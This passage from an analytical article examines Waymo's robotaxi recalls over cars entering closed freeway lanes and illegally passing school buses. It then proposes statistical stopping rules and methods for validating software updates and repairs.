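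Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Separately, Waymo made changes to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered one.

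### Eleven more after the repair

Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin in September, but its cars continued to have incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Eight more occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers's report on the documents for a second recall, 26E086.

The recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo introduced an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The wording suggests the update was meant mainly to keep cars away from closures rather than to help them recognise one. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

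California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, described two incidents from the previous week. On 5 November, three Waymos (not the three from 9 November) entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The dates come from *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

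The timing of the entries shows how misleading a quiet period can be. At a rate of 11 incidents in 40 days, there would have been about 27 in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October. If there were none, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The cars may have met more closures in the autumn, or a later software change may have made them worse at handling closures. There may also have been earlier incidents outside the period that the recall documents cover.

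The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so Waymo's newer hardware has not removed the problem.

### California's order

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways. It announced the order six days later, saying the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The agency added that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

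Waymo suspended public freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It filed the second recall on 19 November. Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 entries in spring caused a collision or an injury, and The Straits Times reports the same for those in autumn. Waymo voluntarily restricted its freeway service in May. It says that it proactively notified state and federal regulators, and that its cars safely drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the November recalls "standard steps" as the company moves into more complex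 driving environments.

The voluntary pause in May counts in Waymo's favour, because the company took its cars off freeways the day after the Bay Area entries. But Waymo also decided when they could return, and that decision proved wrong. The DMV has the stronger case because the same dangerous behaviour came back after a repair, and a car that enters an occupied work zone at speed is a hazard even if it hits no one.

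The figure of 10,000 construction zones a day is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of those zones were presumably on city streets, where Waymo's cars do much of their driving. If the cars had handled that many every day from the launch of public freeway rides to 18 May, the total would be about 1.9 million, or one entry for every 140,000 zones. The number of entries per closed freeway lane or ramp is more relevant and probably much higher.

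### Why crash counts gave no warning

The 24 entries didn't count as crashes because the cars didn't hit anyone or anything. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers would have been a poor guide to freeway safety anyway, since its benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo could therefore report 82% fewer injury crashes on surface streets while its cars were repeatedly driving into closed freeway lanes.

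The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that these entries are nearly harmless. If each entry had a 12% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 24 entries. Even that calculation assumes the entries were independent, but the first 13 happened on only three days.

Federal monitoring has a similar gap because the Standing General Order collects reports of crashes and isn't designed to track cars that enter a construction zone and leave without causing one. IIHS president David Harkey said in July that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". He was discussing crash data, but the problem is worse for dangerous events that don't end in a crash.

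A rising crash count can also be a false alarm. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. A rule that halted expansion whenever the count rose would do so even if the cars were driving better.

### What should halt an expansion

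A useful stopping rule counts precursor events, dangerous acts that could have caused serious harm if someone had been in the way. On freeways, these include entering a closed lane or ramp, failing to obey police and driving at speed past roadworkers. On city streets, they include passing a stopped school bus and driving into floodwater. These events are easier to interpret than hard braking or other near misses, because the car has done something wrong whether or not anyone was close to it.

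To choose the number of events that should halt expansion, a regulator can work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it decides that closed-lane entries should cause no more than 0.01 serious crashes per million freeway miles, which is about Waymo's total rate on surface streets. Suppose also that one entry in 50 would cause a serious crash. The acceptable rate of entries is then

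0.01 ÷ (1/50) = 0.5 per million freeway miles

At exactly the acceptable rate, a fleet would have a 9% chance of two or more entries in a given million miles, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Three entries would therefore be a sensible limit. If the true rate were ten times the acceptable rate, the fleet would reach that limit within a million miles about 88% of the time.

The one in 50 is a guess, and it is the least certain number in this calculation. If one entry in ten would cause a serious crash, the acceptable rate falls to 0.1 per million miles, and the second entry should halt expansion. A regulator that doesn't know the risk should start with the lower limit and raise it only if evidence shows that entries are less dangerous.

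Under either limit, the Phoenix entries would have halted the expansion in April, and Waymo would have had to find the cause before opening freeways in Miami. At 0.5 entries per million miles, cars would average six entries in 12 million freeway miles. Waymo's cars could not have driven that far on Phoenix freeways between 11 and 19 April, given that they had covered only 92 million driverless miles in the city since 2020.

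A limit on expansion would not by itself have kept the existing cars off the freeway, so some events need a faster response:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One entry into a closed lane or ramp | Keep the whole fleet away from that site immediately and review the cause within a day |
| Two or three entries in a million freeway miles, depending on the assumed risk | Open no new freeways and admit no more riders to existing ones |
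| One entry of the same kind after a repair | Withdraw driverless cars from freeways until the company can explain it |

The first response could have helped in Phoenix. Eight days passed between the first entry and the next five, and according to the recall report, the committee's review took place the day after those five. An immediate review might have found the missed closure sign and led Waymo to check other planned closures. In the autumn, the last response would have taken the cars off freeways after the first repeat rather than the eleventh.

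One repeat is a deliberately strict limit. Even a good repair may leave a small chance of failure, so the rule will sometimes withdraw a fleet whose remaining risk is acceptable. That leaves riders worse off, since they may take a slower route or travel with a human driver. Halting expansion does much less harm, because people in the new place go on travelling as before.

The company also has a strong commercial reason to keep its cars on freeways. WFTV reported that Koopman told the New York Times robotaxi companies need freeways to reach airports, which he called "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". It is harder to relax a limit for the sake of a valuable route if the limit was agreed before the service opened.

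The evidence for reopening should also meet a numerical target. The DMV says it will review Waymo's corrections once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. If the target were fewer than one entry into a closed lane per 10,000 closures, Waymo would need 30,000 closures without an entry, by the rule of three. A hundred cars with specialists at the wheel, each meeting ten closures a night, could reach that total in 30 nights. But if they kept passing the same 50 work sites, they would have tested only 50 arrangements of cones, signs and lanes. By the same rule, up to 6% of other arrangements could still lead the cars into a closed lane.

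## Checking software updates and repairs

Every software repair also changes the car, so the earlier safety record comes from a different version. Miles driven by the old version are evidence of the new version's safety only to the extent that the two behave alike. An assessor who pools every version's miles assumes that no update has made the car less safe. That assumption failed in 2025, when a new Waymo release led some cars to drive past stopped school buses.

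A more careful assessor would keep the old miles for the driving that hasn't changed. Let d be the share of miles on which the two versions would act differently, r the old crash rate, and x the unknown crash rate on the miles where they differ. If the old rate still holds everywhere else, the new version's crash rate is

R = (1 − d)r + dx

Waymo's overall rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose an update changes how the car drives on 0.1% of miles. To double the overall rate, the new version would have to average about 670 injury crashes per million of those miles, or one every 1,500 miles. The old version's record is therefore decent evidence that a small update hasn't made the overall rate much worse, but poor evidence about behaviour that rarely shows up in crash counts, such as passing a stopped school bus.

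### The release of August 2025

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, a software release of 20 August 2025 kept that design but changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

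The features that moved the car were old and had not caused this problem until the predictions changed. Engineers could have tested the new prediction method by itself, found it more accurate on average, and still missed the fault. Code that nobody edited can therefore behave differently after an update, so an estimate of d based only on the edited parts can be too low.

The report gives these dates:

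| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the new release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Police issue 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers find the fault while analysing a rise in such events |
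| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a repair outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, 25E084, covering 3,067 systems |

Waymo's monitoring detected the first case without needing a citation, which is a good sign. But the whole fleet wasn't repaired until eight weeks after that case, and the cars kept encountering school buses in the meantime. The fault did not cause any car to hit anyone.

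Waymo's recall did not change how its cars drove, because every affected car already had the new software. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, had written to ask Waymo whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall for it. With a driverless fleet, a recall can record a repair that the company has already made and evaluated itself.

### Reports after the repair

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could check the repair independently. Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had happened since, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because the installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the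 old software.

That can't explain the later violations. The district had counted 20 by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and 24 by mid-January. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it wants to know why. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the totals are confidential and notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

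"Most" is hard to interpret without the totals, because the period after the repair was longer. The repair ended eight weeks after the first known case, and roughly 15 school weeks then remained to the end of March. Most incidents could have come after the repair even if the weekly number had fallen by 40%, but not if the repair had ended nearly all the violations.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026" (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If that is right, it is fairly strong evidence that the citation rate has fallen. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and Waymo's statement in November, so the old rate would have produced about 34 citations. Since there were none, the 95% upper limit on the new rate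 is about 3/20, or 0.15 a week, about 9% of the old rate.

A citation requires a camera or a witness, and police who still issue tickets. The case on 22 September led to no citation, so Waymo's own count of violations would be much better evidence. If the citations stopped only in March, the November repair probably wasn't enough, and something Waymo did later probably ended them.

### The old fault and other causes

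A car can pass a school bus for reasons unrelated to the August fault that led to the recall. On 12 January 2026, for example, a remote agent wrongly told a waiting car that the bus had no active signals. A perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented the agent's mistake.

Some of the other reports don't fit the recalled fault either. The fault affected cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, told School Transportation News that some of the cars didn't stop at all. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that schools in Atlanta counted nine violations from May 2025 onward. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause, though the district didn't give the dates.

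Waymo and the school district could both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cars pass buses illegally 10 times in 5,000 encounters, eight times because of the recalled fault and twice for other reasons. If the repair removes the fault completely, Waymo can truthfully report that it has fixed the defect, even though the district still sees illegal passes at a rate of one in 2,500 encounters.

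Engineers need to separate the causes because each one needs a different repair. If the old fault persists, they should ask why their validation passed the update. If the update created a new fault, they may need to withdraw it. If the remaining cases have several unrelated causes, it may be better to add a rule that overrides the planner and holds the car still whenever the car detects active signals. The figure used to decide whether the cars may drive at school times should include every illegal pass, because the cause makes no difference to the children getting off the bus.

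### Comparing two versions before release

Developers have several ways to find out where a new version behaves differently before they rely on it. Each could have caught or missed the school-bus fault, depending on the conditions. Waymo hasn't explained which checks the August release passed or why they missed the fault.

A regression suite is a set of tests that every new version of the software has to pass, to catch changes that break something that used to work. Engineers add a test for each fault they repair. After this recall, they would want dozens of school-bus tests, with the bus ahead or oncoming, on roads with two lanes or four, and with other traffic waiting behind. If a test ends with a pass as soon as the car stops for the bus, it can't detect a car that drives on five seconds later.

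An update can also reduce the total number of failures in a test suite while introducing new ones. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 10,000 tests. If the update fixes 30 of those failures but causes 20 new ones, the new version fails 40. Engineers should examine the 20 new failures before release, because the miles driven by the old version are no longer evidence that the new one is safe in situations like those.

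In log replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data from past drives into the new version and look for moments when it would have acted differently. Like other open-loop tests, replay is unreliable for judging a whole drive, but it suits this fault well because the failure is the first wrong decision, when the new version would have driven on while the recorded car waited behind the bus. If the fault appears once in 500 encounters, replaying 5,000 recorded encounters should reveal about ten cases. If the versions disagreed in 2% of the encounters, staff would have to review 100 recordings to separate those cases from the harmless differences.

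Engineers can also run the new version in shadow mode, where the old version drives while the new one receives the same live data and records what it would have done. This covers streets, weather and roadworks too recent for the logs. However, the new version always starts from a position the old one chose. If the new version would have stopped closer to the bus, where it was more likely to seem in the way, shadow mode would never put it there.

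The season also limits what a silent run can test. If engineers had run the August release silently in July, they would have tested it around very few school buses, however many miles it covered. Recorded drives from the spring could have filled that gap. A company that tests an update in summer and installs it before the first snow faces the same problem.

### Small first deployments

After these checks, a company can install the new version in a small part of the fleet and compare those cars with the rest, on the same streets and days. This is the first test in which the new version's decisions affect the situations it faces next. If it does badly, the company can restore the old software in a few cars instead of thousands.

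Cars in a small deployment encounter few examples of any one situation, though. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars encounters 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and 5% of the cars get a version that wrongly passes one bus in 500. Those 150 cars would encounter about 150 buses a week, so the company would have a 74% chance of seeing no violations in the first week and a 30% chance of seeing none in the first four weeks.

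Waymo took about four weeks to get from the dated release to broad deployment in September 2025, and the first known case came after the broad deployment. Its report doesn't give the number of cars that had the new version during those weeks. A company could get more evidence from the same number of cars by sending them to areas where school buses are common, with specialists at the wheel to stop any car that starts to pull away.

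### Counting per school bus instead of per mile

Once a version is in service, the company has to monitor each behaviour relative to how often its cars meet the situation involved, which here is a stopped school bus. A rate per mile can change a great deal even when the cars drive the same way, because the number of stopped buses they meet per mile can change.

In October 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If the cars met 3,000 stopped school buses in those miles and illegally passed one in 500, they would commit six violations a week, or 3 per million miles. In July they might meet only 100 stopped school buses over the same mileage. If they still passed one in 500, violations per mile would fall by 97%, so a repair installed in June would appear to work until school resumed in the autumn, even if it had no effect.

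Counting encounters is harder than counting miles. If the software doesn't recognise a bus, the company's log may contain neither an encounter nor a violation, so the worst failures are missing from both counts. Bus cameras provide an independent check. A district could supply the time and place of every stop, and the company could match these with the positions of its cars.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers around school buses requires the number of violations per encounter for both, and Waymo hasn't published either figure. In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In January 2026 he repeated that the cars do better than people and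 said they safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week.

Human drivers set a low standard for obeying school-bus laws. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers break these laws 42 million times a year. Hafezizadeh puts Austin's total at a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before cameras were introduced.

Those Austin figures allow a rough check. About half the school year had passed by mid-January, so all drivers together would have committed about 3,500 violations. Waymo's cars committed 24, or one in every 146. They matched the average driver only if they also made up about one in 146 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. That share seems too high, because Waymo's 21.1 million miles in Austin to June 2026 are about what a thousand or so private cars would cover in the same time, in a city of roughly a million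 people. Waymo's cars work mainly in the busier parts of the city, which would raise their share, but the result is still closer to Koopman's estimate, that they did several times worse than people, than to Peña's claim. The check covers only the months up to January, and the cars may well have become better than human drivers since.

### How many clean encounters a repair needs

To check a repair, Waymo has to decide how many encounters without a violation would be convincing evidence that it worked. Waymo hasn't published its numbers, so the ones here are illustrative.

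Suppose the fault caused a violation once in 500 encounters before the repair. By the 3/n rule, the cars need 1,500 encounters without a violation to bring the 95% upper limit on the new rate down to one in 500.

A useless repair would seldom pass this test, but the test may also reject a repair that helped:

| True rate after the repair | Chance of 1,500 clean encounters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (no improvement) | 5% |
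| 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 97% |

A repair that halves the rate will usually fail this test, which is reasonable when children are crossing. But a clean result shows only that the rate is below one in 500, and a regulator might want a much lower one. Showing that the repair had cut the rate at least tenfold, to one in 5,000, would take 15,000 clean encounters.

If one violation occurs, the company could allow it and extend the test to about 2,400 encounters, but only if it chose that rule at the start.

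The old rate is also uncertain. If "one in 500" comes from 10 violations in 5,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 270 to one in 1,040. If it were one in 1,040, the company would need about 3,100 encounters without a violation to show an improvement.

Easy encounters would make the test much less informative. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. If each car met a bus every two minutes, there were 240 encounters. Even if the fault was as frequent there as on the street, a one-in-500 fault would have had only a 38% chance of appearing at least once. It would probably have been less frequent, since a car park lacks the passing traffic and queues that might lead a car's software to calculate that the car is in the way. Hafezizadeh said there were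 another two or three violations after the test.

A large fleet can collect evidence quickly on real streets. If Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, they could complete 1,500 encounters in about a school week and 15,000 within a couple of months. Specialists could sit at the wheel during these encounters to prevent a crash if the repair failed. Repairs for rarer situations take much longer to check. A fleet that meets a police officer directing traffic 20 times a week would need about a year and a half for 1,500 encounters, and by then its engineers would have changed the software many times.
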